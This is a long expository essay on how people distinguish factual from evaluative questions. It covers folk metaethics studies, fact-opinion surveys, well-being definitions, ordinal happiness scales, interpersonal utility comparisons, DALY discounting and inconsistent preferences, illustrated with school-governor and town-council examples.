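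Much of the gap comes from scoring. When Pölzler and Wright counted as realist every "one is right and the other is wrong" answer about people from the same culture, the realist share for particular statements rose from 11% to 40%. Their design may favor anti-realism, because most tasks offered more anti-realist answers than realist ones and none of the ten statements concerned murder or rape. It seems safe to conclude that most people in these samples were not consistent objectivists, but not that most people are anti-realists.

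Bush and Moss (2020), in *Misunderstanding Metaethics*, doubt that participants were answering the intended question. Goodwin and Darley had asked students to explain the disagreements and excluded only 7 of 102 responses because of misunderstandings. Bush and Moss recoded 100 of the explanations and judged that only 41% clearly attributed the disagreement to different moral views. Another 44% attributed it to something else, and the rest were unclear. One student supposed that a person who approved of a bank robbery must have had extreme circumstances in mind, in which case both people could be right whether or not morality is objective.

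Bush and Moss also cite a study by James Beebe, who asked about a disagreement over whether Julius Caesar drank wine on his 21st birthday. The question has only one correct answer, but 45% of American participants said that both people could be correct. Only 8% said this about whether New York is further north than Los Angeles. Participants probably meant that either person might be right about Caesar, since nobody can now find out. In another study, many children gave the same kind of reason for saying that two people could both be right about why a dog had not eaten its food.

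Using the word "objective" does not solve the problem. Bush and Moss asked 57 Americans what it means to say that moral truth is objective. At most three gave the meaning philosophers intend, that moral truth does not depend on what anyone thinks. Twenty-three gave something closer to the opposite, such as that everyone has different moral views. Bush and Moss coded the answers themselves, by a strict standard, so other coders might have counted more as correct. Even so, getting the same percentages in repeats of such studies would not show what participants had understood.

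Misreadings can also make people look less objectivist than they are. In one experiment, participants were more willing to say that both sides of a moral disagreement could be right when one side came from a remote tribe or another planet. Sousa, Allard and colleagues (2021), in *Folk moral objectivism*, suspected that participants assumed the outsiders did not understand the harmful act. When the researchers changed the design and varied whether an alien could understand the act, they found high rates of objectivism about harm.

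People may also choose an answer for the impression it makes. *Signaling (in)tolerance* (Moss, Montealegre and colleagues, 2025) reports five studies in which participants saw relativists as more tolerant and empathic and objectivists as more morally serious. Participants changed their stated views accordingly when asked to give the answers that would most impress someone who agreed or disagreed with them, but not when simply told that such a person would evaluate them. People therefore know what each stance conveys, but the studies don't show that this knowledge shapes their ordinary answers.

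### Telling fact from opinion

Political scientists have tested a simpler skill, telling whether evidence could prove or disprove a statement. In a 2019 survey analysed in *Fact-opinion differentiation* (Mettler and Mondak, 2024), 2,500 Americans labelled twelve statements as fact or opinion. False statements counted as statements of fact, since evidence can disprove them. Respondents labelled 60% of the statements correctly on average, compared with 50% expected from guessing, and 46% of respondents did no better than chance.

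The hardest item was the claim that the Earth is between 5,000 and 10,000 years old, which only 26% called a statement of fact. Mettler and Mondak suspect that many respondents knew it was false but thought that people who believe it are entitled to their opinion.

Pew Research Center (2018) had used ten of the same statements in an earlier survey of 5,035 US adults, who got 69% right. Mettler and Mondak's respondents got 65% right on those ten. *That's just, like, your opinion*, by Goldberg and Marquart, reports that people in ten European countries also had considerable difficulty recognizing both facts and opinions among statements about the European Union.

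Many errors followed party lines. In Pew's survey, 81% of Democrats but only 49% of Republicans said it was an opinion that illegal immigrants are a very big problem for the country. The pattern reversed for the statement that a $15 minimum wage is essential to the health of the economy, which 83% of Republicans and 62% of Democrats called an opinion. Mettler and Mondak found that people with more education and political knowledge made fewer errors overall, but hardly fewer partisan ones. People made more partisan errors the more warmly they felt towards their own party's leaders compared with the other party's.

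Some of these "errors" are defensible. The minimum wage statement counted as an opinion, but it includes a prediction about the economy that evidence could contradict. Mettler and Mondak concede that their item about ISIS losing "a significant portion" of its territory is borderline, because people can disagree about what is significant. Respondents who noticed both the factual and the evaluative part of such a statement still had to choose one label. Low scores therefore partly reflect the lack of a "some of each" option, although that doesn't explain why the errors followed party lines.

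Partisans may also be supporting their side instead of saying what they think, which political scientists call expressive responding. Graham and Yair's *Less Partisan but No More Competent* examined this in fact-opinion tasks and, as its title indicates, found less partisanship but no greater skill. Inside Story, an Australian magazine, describes a related experiment in which payments and on-screen appeals for accuracy significantly reduced the differences between the parties on factual questions about petrol prices, poverty and the federal debt. Motivation can apparently reduce bias without making people better at telling facts from opinions.

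### Moral judgment in factual answers

People's moral views can affect how they answer a question even after they have correctly identified it as factual. Joshua Knobe showed this in *Intentional Action and Side Effects in Ordinary Language* (2003). He told people in a Manhattan park about a company chairman who approves a programme to raise profits, knowing that it will also harm the environment and not caring. 82% said that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally. In another version, the programme helps the environment and the chairman cares just as little. Only 23% said that he helped it intentionally. Many Labs 2, an international replication project published in 2018, found the same difference with thousands of participants.

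Researchers disagree about why. Blame may distort people's view of what the chairman intended, or the ordinary meaning of "intentionally" may already depend on whether an outcome is bad. An investigator can avoid the dispute by asking separately whether the chairman foresaw the effect and whether he aimed at it. In both versions, he foresaw it but didn't aim at it.

Moral views can also affect beliefs about consequences. Brittany Liu and Peter Ditto, in *What Dilemma?* (2013), found that the more people thought an act was wrong in itself, the fewer benefits and the more harms they expected from it. This might have been because people condemned acts they already thought were harmful. So in one study, participants read essays arguing that capital punishment was inherently moral or immoral. The essays gave no information about its effects, but reading them changed participants' beliefs about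 its harms and benefits.

That is a serious problem for the school governors. Those who think spanking is wrong in itself will tend to believe that it also fails to reduce disruption, while its supporters will tend to believe that it works, so each side will see little conflict between its values and the facts. Schein and Gray argue in *The Theory of Dyadic Morality* that people perceive harm intuitively and as a matter of degree, rather than through objective reasoning. If so, "Does it harm pupils?" is a riskier question than whether it causes injuries or later anxiety.

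In *True Happiness* (2017), Jonathan Phillips and colleagues report a similar effect on judgments of happiness. People were less willing to call someone happy if that person led an immoral life, even when the person felt good and was satisfied with life. Academics who study happiness showed the effect too. This did not seem to be because participants doubted that the person felt good. Moral value appears to be part of what many people mean by "happy", which makes "she is happy" a mixed claim, meaning an empirical claim that uses a term whose definition includes a value judgment.

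### Words that describe and evaluate

Some philosophers think that words that both describe and evaluate undermine the whole attempt to separate factual questions from conventional ones. Bauer and Meyerhuber (2020), in *Empirical Research and Normative Theory*, list Hilary Putnam, Philippa Foot and Iris Murdoch among the prominent critics of a sharp division between facts and values. Putnam's best-known example, in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002), is the word "cruel". Calling a teacher cruel criticises the teacher and also describes what the teacher is like. Philosophers call such concepts thick, in contrast to thin ones such as "wrong", which describe little about an act.

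The usual reply is that speakers can restate the descriptive part in other words. Instead of asking whether a teacher was cruel, a school's governors can ask whether the teacher hit a pupil, knew how much it would hurt and enjoyed it. Witnesses can answer those questions, and the governors can then decide what to think of the conduct. This works well for a particular incident, where people can list the details that matter to them.

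It works less well as a general definition. Defining "cruel" as "causing great suffering" fails because, as Putnam pointed out, surgeons before anaesthesia caused terrible pain without normally being cruel. Someone who deliberately leads a young person away from developing a great talent may be very cruel without causing any obvious pain. Adding "unnecessary" excludes the surgeons, but deciding which suffering is necessary requires another value judgment. Putnam concluded that nobody can say what "cruel" describes without using that word or a close synonym.

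The reply therefore fails when people need a rule for cases they have not yet imagined. If the school bans "cruel punishments", no list of acts written today will include everything the governors would want banned. Whoever applies the ban will have to share, or at least understand, the governors' view of what makes cruelty bad. But the governors can still separate the questions in each case as it comes up, and Putnam's argument does not make the amount of pain a punishment causes a matter of opinion.

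Evaluative words might also make a claim sound more factual. Of Pölzler and Wright's ten statements, the one that drew the most realist answers (28%) said that men who violently punish their children are cruel. But "Martin Luther King was a righteous man" drew only 9%, and the statements differed in much more than their wording, so this is weak evidence.

### Asking a panel to sort

Panel members will sort questions better if they are given the three questions at the start of this section, with worked examples, than if they are simply offered the labels "fact" and "opinion" or asked what is "objective". None of these studies tested those three questions, so it makes sense to try them first on items with clear answers, including a false factual claim and one that nobody can check, like the one about Caesar's wine. "Nobody knows" and "there is nothing to know" should be separate options. There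 should also be an option for "part of each", and anyone who chooses it should say what the parts are.

Bush and Moss note that teaching participants philosophical distinctions has a drawback for research, because the results then show what people think after instruction, not what they thought before. This isn't a problem for a panel, whose job is to sort questions well. Training takes patience, though, since only 35% of Pölzler and Wright's student participants correctly classified all 14 practice sentences at the first attempt. Asking panel members for a written reason with each answer would reveal many of the remaining misunderstandings, such as when a member is imagining a different bank robbery.

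Choosing well-informed members will not remove partisan error, so the panel should include people from opposing sides. They may disagree about morality as well as policy. In *Studies reveal the real political divide is over the nature of morality*, Goyal draws on research in 59 countries to argue that left and right are divided over whether morality is absolute or relative. An organiser can check for bias by pairing similar claims that favour different sides. For example, a member is applying the evidence question inconsistently if they call a forecast of job losses from a higher minimum wage a fact but a forecast of job gains an opinion.

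Members should sort the questions in private before discussing them, in case they are choosing answers to impress one another. It is also better if the people estimating a policy's consequences don't hear moral arguments about it first, because reading such arguments changed people's estimates in Liu and Ditto's study. If a question contains a word like "harm", "cruel" or "happy", the organiser can ask members to replace it with what they would look for in this case.

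The organiser should not settle the remaining disagreements by majority vote. If nine members call a question a matter of opinion and the tenth describes a study that would answer it, the tenth is right. If all ten call it factual but none can say what evidence would bear on it, they may only be expressing how strongly they agree.

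## Welfare effects and the scales used to measure them

The town council choosing a speed limit might also ask whether slower traffic would make residents better off. To answer, it needs an account of what counts as being better off, a measurement of how much each resident would gain or lose, and a rule for weighing one resident's gain against another's loss. The measurement is a factual subquestion once the council has chosen an account. The account and the rule are mostly value commitments, with some convention mixed in. Anyone who reports "the effect on welfare" as a single number has already chosen an account and a rule.

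### What counts as being better off

Psychologists who study well-being mostly use one of three conceptions. Some treat it as a balance of pleasant over unpleasant feelings and ask people how they feel at various moments. Others treat it as satisfaction with life as a whole and ask for an overall rating. A third group treats it as good functioning, including competence, relationships and a sense of meaning. Many economists instead equate welfare with getting what one prefers.

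In *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, the philosopher Alexandrova argues that "long commutes are associated with lower well-being" differs from an ordinary scientific claim. She calls it a mixed claim because the definition of one of its variables presupposes a value judgment. If researchers define well-being as life satisfaction, they can test the claim empirically by comparing people with long and short commutes and checking whether the long-distance commuters were gloomier people to begin with. But these comparisons would not show that life satisfaction is the right thing to measure.

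The definition also limits what researchers can find. Those who use life satisfaction questionnaires will never find that someone who complains constantly is doing well, and those who measure only feelings will never find that a tortured artist is doing well, even if the artist warmly endorses that life.

To show that the definition of well-being matters for policy, Alexandrova cites a 2010 paper by Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton, which found that high incomes improved people's evaluation of their lives but not their day-to-day feelings. On that evidence, whether economic growth makes well-off people better off depends on the definition. In 2023, Kahneman, Matthew Killingsworth and Barbara Mellers concluded that feelings do keep improving with income for most people. This later evidence showed that the two definitions disagree less than they once seemed to, but evidence could not have shown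 which definition to use if the disagreement had remained.

Ernest Nagel, a philosopher of science, thought researchers could avoid endorsing any definition of well-being by reporting only conditional claims, such as that *if* well-being is life satisfaction, long commutes go with less of it. Alexandrova replies that somebody still has to choose which conditional claims to study. Researchers cannot simply adopt their community's definition, because its members disagree, and they cannot test every definition in the history of philosophy, which includes well-being as knowledge of God. Leaving the choice to philosophers would not work well either, because value questions, such as what counts as healthy parental involvement, come up throughout the research, and researchers' factual knowledge helps answer them. For example, developmental psychologists consider attachment crucial to children's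 well-being because they know how living in institutions affected orphans.

Alexandrova sees two main dangers in mixed claims. Researchers may impose a view of well-being that the people they study have good reason to reject, or they may fail to notice that they are making a value judgment at all. She proposes three rules:

1. State the value judgments behind the measure, and acknowledge the alternatives.
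2. Check whether the finding holds under all the definitions in dispute. If it does, there is no need to choose between them.
3. If it does not, put the choice to a public deliberation that includes scholars of well-being, the researchers, the officials who will use the results and the people those results will affect.

Her example of the third rule is a consultation that the UK's Office for National Statistics held between 2010 and 2012. The office asked the public whether a proposed list of measures gave a complete picture of well-being, and the final list includes happiness and life satisfaction alongside life expectancy and education. A long list avoids excluding anyone's view, but if life expectancy rises while life satisfaction falls, the council still needs weights to say whether people are better off.

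Holroyd, in *Evaluating Alexandrova on Nagel*, accepts that choosing a definition always involves values but thinks researchers should still state their findings conditionally. Suppose an economist measures social class by asking people which class they belong to, and finds that it predicts saving. On Holroyd's view, the economist should report that class predicts saving if class is defined by self-identification. Without that condition, a later researcher who defines class by occupation could easily misuse the result. Stating the condition also prompts others to test other definitions, and the economist can still argue for one definition elsewhere in the article. Holroyd seems right, and the practical difference from Alexandrova's first rule is small. A council that receives only conditional findings must still decide which condition to act on.

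Hawkins (2019), in *Diversity of Meaning and the Value of a Concept*, objects to a different part of Alexandrova's work, her view that "well-being" properly means different things in different settings. Social workers might say that an expectant mother has well-being if she has enough money and support. Hawkins allows that this may be a correct use of the word, but argues that people also need a concept of how someone is doing all things considered. Without that concept, they could not criticise the social workers' standard when it no longer reflects how mothers' lives are going.

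Whether a council counts happiness or preferences matters only when the two favour different options. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier? What Do You Think You Would Choose?* (2012), Daniel Benjamin, Ori Heffetz, Miles Kimball and Alex Rees-Jones studied how often that happens. They gave respondents pairs of options, such as a well-paid job that leaves time for six hours' sleep a night and a lower-paid job that allows more sleep, and asked which they would choose and which would make them happier. The two answers matched about 83% of the time.

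The mismatches were systematic. People tended to choose the option with more money more often than they expected it to make them happier, and their choices also reflected purpose, control over their lives, their family's happiness and social status. These goals are part of people's welfare if welfare means preference satisfaction, but if it means happiness, people trade their own welfare against them. The choices were hypothetical and the happiness was only predicted, so the 83% does not show how often people's real choices make them happier.

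### The distance between two answers

Suppose the council settles on happiness and asks residents whether they are "not too happy" (1), "pretty happy" (2) or "very happy" (3). Earlier research on the word "happy" suggests that some residents will be answering a partly moral question, but a further problem arises even if they all mean the same thing by it. Say everyone in group A answers 2, while in group B 55% answer 3 and 45% answer 1.

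| Scores for the three answers | Mean of group A | Mean of group B |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| 1, 2.5, 3 | 2.5 | 2.1 |

Group B is happier on the usual scores, but group A is happier if "pretty happy" is scored far enough above the midpoint between the other two answers. The answers are only ranked, so they fit both sets of scores equally well.

The economists Bond and Lang (2014), in *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales*, make a more general argument. Each answer covers a range of happiness, and people who give the same answer may be anywhere in that range. Researchers who want to compare averages therefore have to assume something about how happiness is distributed. In one of Bond and Lang's examples, the groups answer as follows:

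| | Not too happy | Pretty happy | Very happy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 55% | 25% | 20% |
| Group B | 55% | 30% | 15% |

Group A has the higher mean under any scoring that gives better answers higher scores. But if happiness is normally distributed in each group and the boundaries between the answers are set at 0 and 1, the means that fit the data are −0.18 for group A and −0.14 for group B, so group B has the higher mean. Group A's extra "very happy" answers imply that its members' happiness is more spread out. Since more than half of them are below the lower boundary, the wider spread also puts many of them far below it.

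Bond and Lang prove that this kind of problem is almost unavoidable. If two groups' distributions have the same general shape but different spreads, they cross. Stretching the happiness scale on one side of the crossing can reverse which group has the higher average, without changing anyone's answer. This problem doesn't arise for height, because people agree that a centimetre is the same length everywhere on the ruler. Bond and Lang compare measuring happiness to measuring height when nobody can agree whether to use centimetres or their logarithm.

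*The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales: Empirical Results* (Bond and Lang, 2018) later tested nine well-known findings, including those on marriage, disability and age. None held without an assumption about how happiness is distributed. One was the Easterlin paradox, the observation that average happiness may fail to rise as a country gets richer. If happiness is normally distributed, average happiness in American data from 1973 to 2006 fell slightly as income grew. The trend disappears if happiness has a long tail of very unhappy people, with a skew parameter about a third of that of American incomes. But to get a statistically significant rise in happiness, Bond and Lang had to assume roughly as much skew as American incomes have. The data are therefore not good evidence that growth either lowered or raised happiness.

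### How people use the scales

The usual reply is that scales can be good enough without being perfect. *A Happy Probability* (2024) argues that researchers should ask how close the answers are to being equally spaced, and whether any departure from equal spacing matters in practice. Both are factual questions, and there is now a good deal of evidence on them.

Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, used surveys from Britain, Germany and Australia, going back as far as 1984, to track what tens of thousands of people did after rating their satisfaction. The less satisfied people were with their home, partner or job, the more likely they were to leave by the following year, and each step down the scale raised the probability by a roughly similar amount. In 9 of 12 comparisons, which also covered health and hospital visits, one satisfaction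 rating predicted behaviour better than a set of economic and social variables, though often only slightly.

This is good evidence that the numbers carry information, but weaker evidence that they are equally spaced, because that conclusion depends on equal changes in feeling producing equal changes in the chance of leaving. Bond and Lang had already pointed out that tying happiness to an outcome may give different scales for different outcomes, such as leaving a job and suicide.

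For a June 2026 revision of *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2025), Kaiser and Lepinteur had 1,127 American and British adults rate their life satisfaction from 0 to 10 and then place sliders on a line to show how far apart they took the numbers to be. They scored each person's spacing by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps by its largest possible value. The score runs from 0, when all the gaps are equal, to 1, when a single gap takes up the whole range.

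The average was 0.17 after the researchers excluded people who failed attention or comprehension checks and corrected for low effort. About 36% said they had wanted exactly equal gaps, and very few scored above 0.5. Most of the other methods they tried, such as comparing people's ratings of their own height with their actual height, gave lower averages.

With three answers, the unevenness score is the difference between the two gaps as a share of the whole range. Scoring the answers 1, 2.5 and 3 makes the gaps 75% and 25%, so the unevenness is 0.5, which is more than almost anyone reported. But the ranking of groups A and B in the first table reverses once the middle answer is worth more than 2.1, where the gaps are about 55% and 45% and the unevenness is only 0.1. If people use three-point scales much as they use longer ones, that ranking is unreliable. If 75% of group B had answered 3,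 its mean would have been 2.5, and only an implausibly uneven scale could have put group A ahead.

Kaiser and Lepinteur applied the same test to 28,522 estimates from 73 economics papers on well-being. About 60% of the estimates would change sign under some spacing of the answers, for example from an apparent harm to a benefit. The share falls to about 25% if the spacing can be no more uneven than it is for people on average. Among the papers' main estimates, spacing within that limit reversed almost none that were statistically significant at the 5% level, though it could easily make barely significant estimates insignificant.

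Changing the assumed spacing between points on a happiness scale usually doesn't change whether unemployment appears harmful or income beneficial. But the amount of income that would make up for losing a job varies a lot, even under plausible spacings. Weights taken from happiness data are also sensitive to the spacing, because they are ratios of the same kind.

The evidence largely answers the objection about spacing, at least for well-established effects. On the deeper worry about differences within each answer, Kaiser and Lepinteur report that replacing the usual whole-number scale with a continuous one made almost no difference to their results. They do not address whether one person's 6 means the same as another's. Bond and Lang tested a version of this, whether different groups draw the lines between answers in the same places, using surveys with at least four possible answers. Assuming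 a normal distribution or a stretched version of one, they rejected it in every test.

### Comparing one person with another

In the 1930s the economist Lionel Robbins argued that comparing people's satisfactions has no scientific basis. Most economists came to agree, and according to *The comparability of subjective scales*, they effectively gave up on measuring or comparing people's feelings until interest returned in the 1970s.

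The modern doubt about adding up different people's welfare concerns the units. Economists assign utilities to outcomes so that a person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. Like a temperature scale, a utility scale has an arbitrary zero and unit, so multiplying all of one person's utilities by ten describes the same preferences. Suppose one plan gives Adam 5 and Eve 2, and another gives each of them 3. The first plan has the higher total, 7 against 6. If we multiply Eve's utilities by ten, the second has the higher total, 33 against 25.

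John Harsanyi replied in 1953 that people also have preferences about being in one another's position. Adam can ask whether he would rather be himself washing the dishes or be Eve washing them. If his answers are consistent, they put his outcomes and Eve's on a single scale. Eve can build a scale the same way, but hers may not match Adam's. Harsanyi assumed that people are similar enough, at some basic level, to agree.

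Narens and Skyrms (2017), in *Accommodation dynamics for comparing utilities with others*, do without that assumption. They develop a suggestion by Narens and Luce (1983) that people who know each other well settle on an exchange rate between their utilities, and then mistake it for a fact. Write u for Adam's scale, which covers both people's outcomes. Adam's trade-off constant is

a = [u(Eve's best) − u(Eve's worst)] / [u(Adam's best) − u(Adam's worst)]

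Adam can use his scale to compare the range of Eve's outcomes with the range of his own. The ratio of Eve's range to his stays the same if he changes the zero or unit of his scale. The same ratio measured on Eve's scale is a constant, e.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that washing up lowers Adam's welfare by 30% of his range and Eve's by 20% of hers. Eve's loss in Adam's units is 0.2 times the constant that converts her units to his, so Adam should wash up if the constant is above 1.5. Adam thinks it is 2 and Eve thinks it is 1. Each wants to spare whoever minds more, so both offer to wash up. They then discuss the disagreement and adjust their estimates of the constant. In Narens and Skyrms's example, Adam moves one eighth of the way towards Eve's number each time, and Eve moves two eighths of the way towards his. The table shows the results at these speeds and with the speeds swapped.

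| | Adam's and Eve's constants, if Eve moves faster | Adam's and Eve's constants, if Adam moves faster |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2.00 and 1.00 | 2.00 and 1.00 |
| After one round | 1.88 and 1.25 | 1.75 and 1.13 |
| After four rounds | 1.72 and 1.56 | 1.44 and 1.28 |
| In the long run | 1.67 and 1.67 | 1.33 and 1.33 |

By the fourth round, Adam and Eve agree on who minds more. They agree that whoever moves more slowly should wash up, although their feelings about dishes are the same whichever of them is slower.

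Narens and Skyrms prove that agreement doesn't depend on these particular fractions. Let f(d) be the gap that remains after a round that began with a gap of d. If f is continuous, f(0) = 0, and f(d) is smaller than d whenever d is above zero, the gap approaches zero over repeated rounds. The shrinking gaps must approach some limit. Because f is continuous, a round that began at that limit would leave the gap unchanged, and only a gap of zero has that property. If Adam and Eve bargain strategically, they may move apart instead.

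If Narens and Skyrms are right, the exchange rate between two people's welfare scales is a conventional choice, but it still matters because it determines who does the dishes. However, their proof shows only that people could come to agree even if there were no fact to discover. Two people estimating a tree's height might also agree by splitting the difference, even though the tree has an actual height.

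One possible test is to compare conversion rates within a group of three people. If Eve's utilities count double when converted to Adam's, and Adam's count double when converted to Susanne's, then Eve's should count four times as much when converted to Susanne's. But Eve and Susanne, talking separately, might have settled on a rate of three. Narens and Luce expected such inconsistencies, although Narens and Skyrms note that the data would be hard to find. If the rates were inconsistent, at least one pair would have been wrong to think it had discovered a fact. There could still be a fact to discover, since people also make inconsistent estimates of real quantities.

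In *Does utilitarianism need a rethink?*, Browning and Veit (2021) raise this objection to a later book by Narens and Skyrms, which states outright that no exchange rate is truer than another. Browning and Veit argue that because people have similar brains and a shared evolutionary history, there could be facts about whose pain is more intense, even if nobody can measure them yet. *Intraspecific economics* finds the simple version of this evolutionary argument unconvincing because so much of human thinking is culturally learned, but concludes that adding cultural evolution makes it plausible that people can sometimes compare utilities. Whether the intensity of pain can be compared between people would then be a factual subquestion, even if couples settle who washes up by convention.

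The book also offers multiplication as a way to combine utilities without an exchange rate. In the example of the two plans, the products are 10 and 9. Multiplying Eve's utilities by ten changes the products to 100 and 90, so the first plan ranks higher either way. As Browning and Veit explain, the method needs a meaningful zero and can't handle plans that mix pleasure with pain or affect different groups of people. It also tends to favour equal shares. People will disagree about whether it should, so a council that multiplies utilities to avoid choosing an exchange rate is still making a disputed choice.

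### How health researchers changed a convention

Researchers who compare diseases across countries need a way to add up welfare, though philosophers haven't agreed on one. Many use the disability-adjusted life year, or DALY. It counts the years of life that people lose by dying early, plus the years they live with an illness multiplied by its severity.

The Global Burden of Disease study, which made the DALY widely known in the 1990s, originally applied two further adjustments. It weighted a year lived at age x by 0.1658 × x × e^(−0.04x), which is about 0.7 at age 5, 1.5 at age 25 and 0.7 at age 70. It also discounted future years by 3% a year. In the 2010 edition, published in 2012, Christopher Murray and colleagues dropped both adjustments after consulting philosophers and economists. Since then, a healthy year has counted the same at any age and in any calendar year.

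Discounting alone can change which programme looks better. Suppose one programme prevents 100 deaths of infants who would each have lived 80 more years, and another prevents 180 deaths of adults who would each have lived 30 more.

| | Programme for infants | Programme for adults |
|---|---|---|
| Years saved, with no discounting | 8,000 | 5,400 |
| Years saved, discounted at 3% | 3,031 | 3,561 |

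The facts about health are the same in both rows. Part of the choice between them is conventional, since national totals are comparable only if everyone uses the same rule, and several rules would serve. This is why the 2010 study recalculated its 1990 figures when it changed the rule. But the choice also involves a value commitment. People had reasons for the original adjustments, including that children and the elderly often depend on adults of working age, and critics had reasons for rejecting them. Anyone who reads a ranking of diseases in DALYs needs to know which rule the analysts used, because a different one might change the order.

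### Findings that hold on every reasonable scale

Some findings hold under all of these choices. To check whether a finding depends on the spacing of answers, Kaiser and Lepinteur use a simple test from work by Caspar Kaiser and Maarten Vendrik, who had earlier replied to Bond and Lang in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?* (2020). The test compares the share of each group that answered above each point on the scale. If one group's share is never lower and is higher at least once, that group has the higher mean however the answers are scored, as long as better answers get higher scores.

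Groups A and B in the small example fail the test. Group A has the larger share of answers above 1 (100% against 55%), but group B has the larger share above 2 (55% against 0%). If the 45% of group B who answered 1 had answered 2 instead, group B would pass.

Bond and Lang's condition is stricter, because it allows for any differences among people who give the same answer. On a three-point scale, nobody in the happier group may give the lowest answer and nobody in the other group may give the highest. The share of the happier group giving the highest answer must also be at least as large as the share of the other group giving the middle answer. Surveys of large groups will hardly ever meet this condition, and none of Bond and Lang's nine cases did.

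If a change makes some residents better off and none worse off, total welfare rises whatever exchange rate is used to compare their utilities. Few policies meet that standard exactly, but a council can work out which exchange rates would make a policy harmful overall and ask whether anyone would defend those rates.

A council can also consider particular outcomes rather than the happiness scale. Bond and Lang argue that survey answers from Moving to Opportunity, an American experiment that helped families leave poor neighbourhoods, cannot show that moving made people happier on average. But they say there is strong evidence that moving reduced symptoms of depression, which is an improvement on nearly every account of welfare.

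## When inconsistent preferences are mistakes

Economists who equate welfare with getting what one prefers need people's preferences to be consistent, but often they aren't. Suppose a town council asks a resident to compare, two at a time, three ways to make the main road safer: a lower speed limit, speed cameras and a pedestrian crossing. The resident prefers the lower speed limit to the cameras, the cameras to the crossing, and the crossing to the lower speed limit. Whichever measure the council picks, the resident would prefer another.

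These answers break transitivity, the rule that whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Decision theorists call a rule of consistent choice like this an axiom. The three answers are enough to prove that the resident has broken it. Whether the resident regards that as a mistake is a psychological question that an experiment can answer. Even if they do, it may still be open which answer should change.

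Reversing any one of the three preferences removes the cycle. If the resident decides that B is better than A, the order becomes B, C, A. Reversing the preference for B over C gives C, A, B, and reversing the preference for C over A gives A, B, C. Each measure comes first in one of these orders and last in another. A resident who accepts transitivity has to change some answer, but logic alone doesn't determine which one. The resident may have a reason to change a particular answer, for example because one comparison was hasty or much closer than the others. Without such a reason, an official who makes the resident's preferences consistent is choosing which measure ranks first.

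### The money pump

The best-known argument against cyclical preferences is the money pump. Suppose a concertgoer has the same cycle over three tickets and would pay slightly more than $1 to swap any of them for the one she prefers to it. She holds ticket C. A dealer offers her B in exchange for C and $1, and she accepts because she prefers B. The dealer then offers A for B and $1, and finally C for A and $1. She accepts both, and now has the ticket she started with and $3 less.

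The main reply, which the philosopher Frederic Schick made in 1986, is that she can foresee this. If she knows which three trades the dealer plans to offer, and that the dealer will leave if she refuses one, she can reason backwards from the last trade. If she held A, she would pay to swap it for C, so trading B for A would leave her holding C and $3 poorer. She would rather keep B, so she makes the first trade and refuses the second, having paid $1 for a ticket she prefers to the one she started with.

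Wlodek Rabinowicz showed in 2000 that a more persistent dealer can still exploit her. Suppose the dealer will visit three times whatever she does, each time offering the ticket she prefers to the one she is holding. If she refuses on the first visit, the trades start on the second, and she ends up with A, $2 poorer. If she accepts, she ends up with C, $3 poorer. She prefers C to A by more than a dollar, so she accepts, knowing she will lose $3. She could avoid this by resolving at the start to refuse every offer, but then she would have to turn down trades she wants when the dealer offers them.

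So cyclical preferences can cost a person money under some conditions, and whether a particular dealer could exploit a particular person is a factual question. The risk of losing money is a reason to avoid cycles, but a weaker one for a resident whom nobody is charging to switch between road safety measures. The risk also doesn't show which preference is mistaken, since any of the three repairs would prevent the loss.

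### Savage's correction

Most research on violations of axioms concerns lotteries. In 1952 the economist Maurice Allais gave the statistician Leonard Savage two problems like the following, in which someone draws one of 100 tickets.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2 to 11 | Tickets 12 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem 1, safe lottery | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Problem 1, risky lottery | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
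| Problem 2, safe lottery | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| Problem 2, risky lottery | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people choose the safe lottery in problem 1 and the risky one in problem 2. The independence axiom rules this out. It requires that a preference between two lotteries stay the same when each is mixed with the same third lottery, so a part the two lotteries share should not affect the choice. In each problem, the two lotteries have the same outcomes on tickets 12 to 100, and without those tickets the two problems are identical.

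The conflict also shows up in the arithmetic. Let u be the value of $1 million to the chooser and v the value of $5 million, and let winning nothing have a value of 0. Someone who ranks lotteries by their average value and takes the safe option in problem 1 must have u > 0.10v + 0.89u, which simplifies to 0.11u > 0.10v. Taking the risky option in problem 2 requires 0.10v > 0.11u, so no values of u and v are consistent with both choices.

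Savage had helped develop the theory that these choices violate, but he made them too. After thinking about the tickets, he switched to the safe lottery in problem 2 and wrote that he had corrected an error. Switching to the risky lottery in problem 1 instead would have made his choices just as consistent. Allais thought there was no error to correct, because it can be reasonable to pay extra for certainty, and only the safe lottery in problem 1 offers it.

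In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested whether other people would side with Savage. They had 29 people make hypothetical choices in a version of these problems, read an argument for the opposite choice, and choose again. Breaking the axiom was still the most common pattern afterwards. The sample was small, but *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) cites two larger recent studies with the same result. In one, 147 people chose between lotteries for real money, and about 41% broke the axiom both before and after reading an argument.

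The total was stable even though many people changed their choices. About half of those who read Savage's argument switched to following the axiom, while over a third of those who read Allais's argument switched to violating it. So when someone revises a choice after reading one side's argument, it isn't clear that they have corrected a mistake, since the other side's argument might have changed their mind too.

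### Letting people reconsider

A fairer test shows people their own conflicting choices without arguing for either. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, did this with 596 Cornell students, who made hypothetical choices about investing for retirement. The students saw the same investments in several formats. For example, one format showed a gamble in two stages, and another showed only the final probabilities.

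When a student's choices in two formats conflicted, the computer displayed both and asked whether the situations were different enough to justify different choices. Students who wanted to make the same choice in both could pick either option, or change their minds and keep their original choices. About half of the pairs displayed did not conflict. These were placebos, included to test whether students would change their answers merely because a researcher had asked about them.

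The 237 students who returned for a second session two to four weeks later made 46.0% of the conflicting pairs consistent and changed only 1.9% of the placebos. From the start of the first session to the end of the second, their inconsistencies between formats fell from 22.4% to 8.4% of the possible number, and their intransitivities fell from 38.1% to 5.3%.

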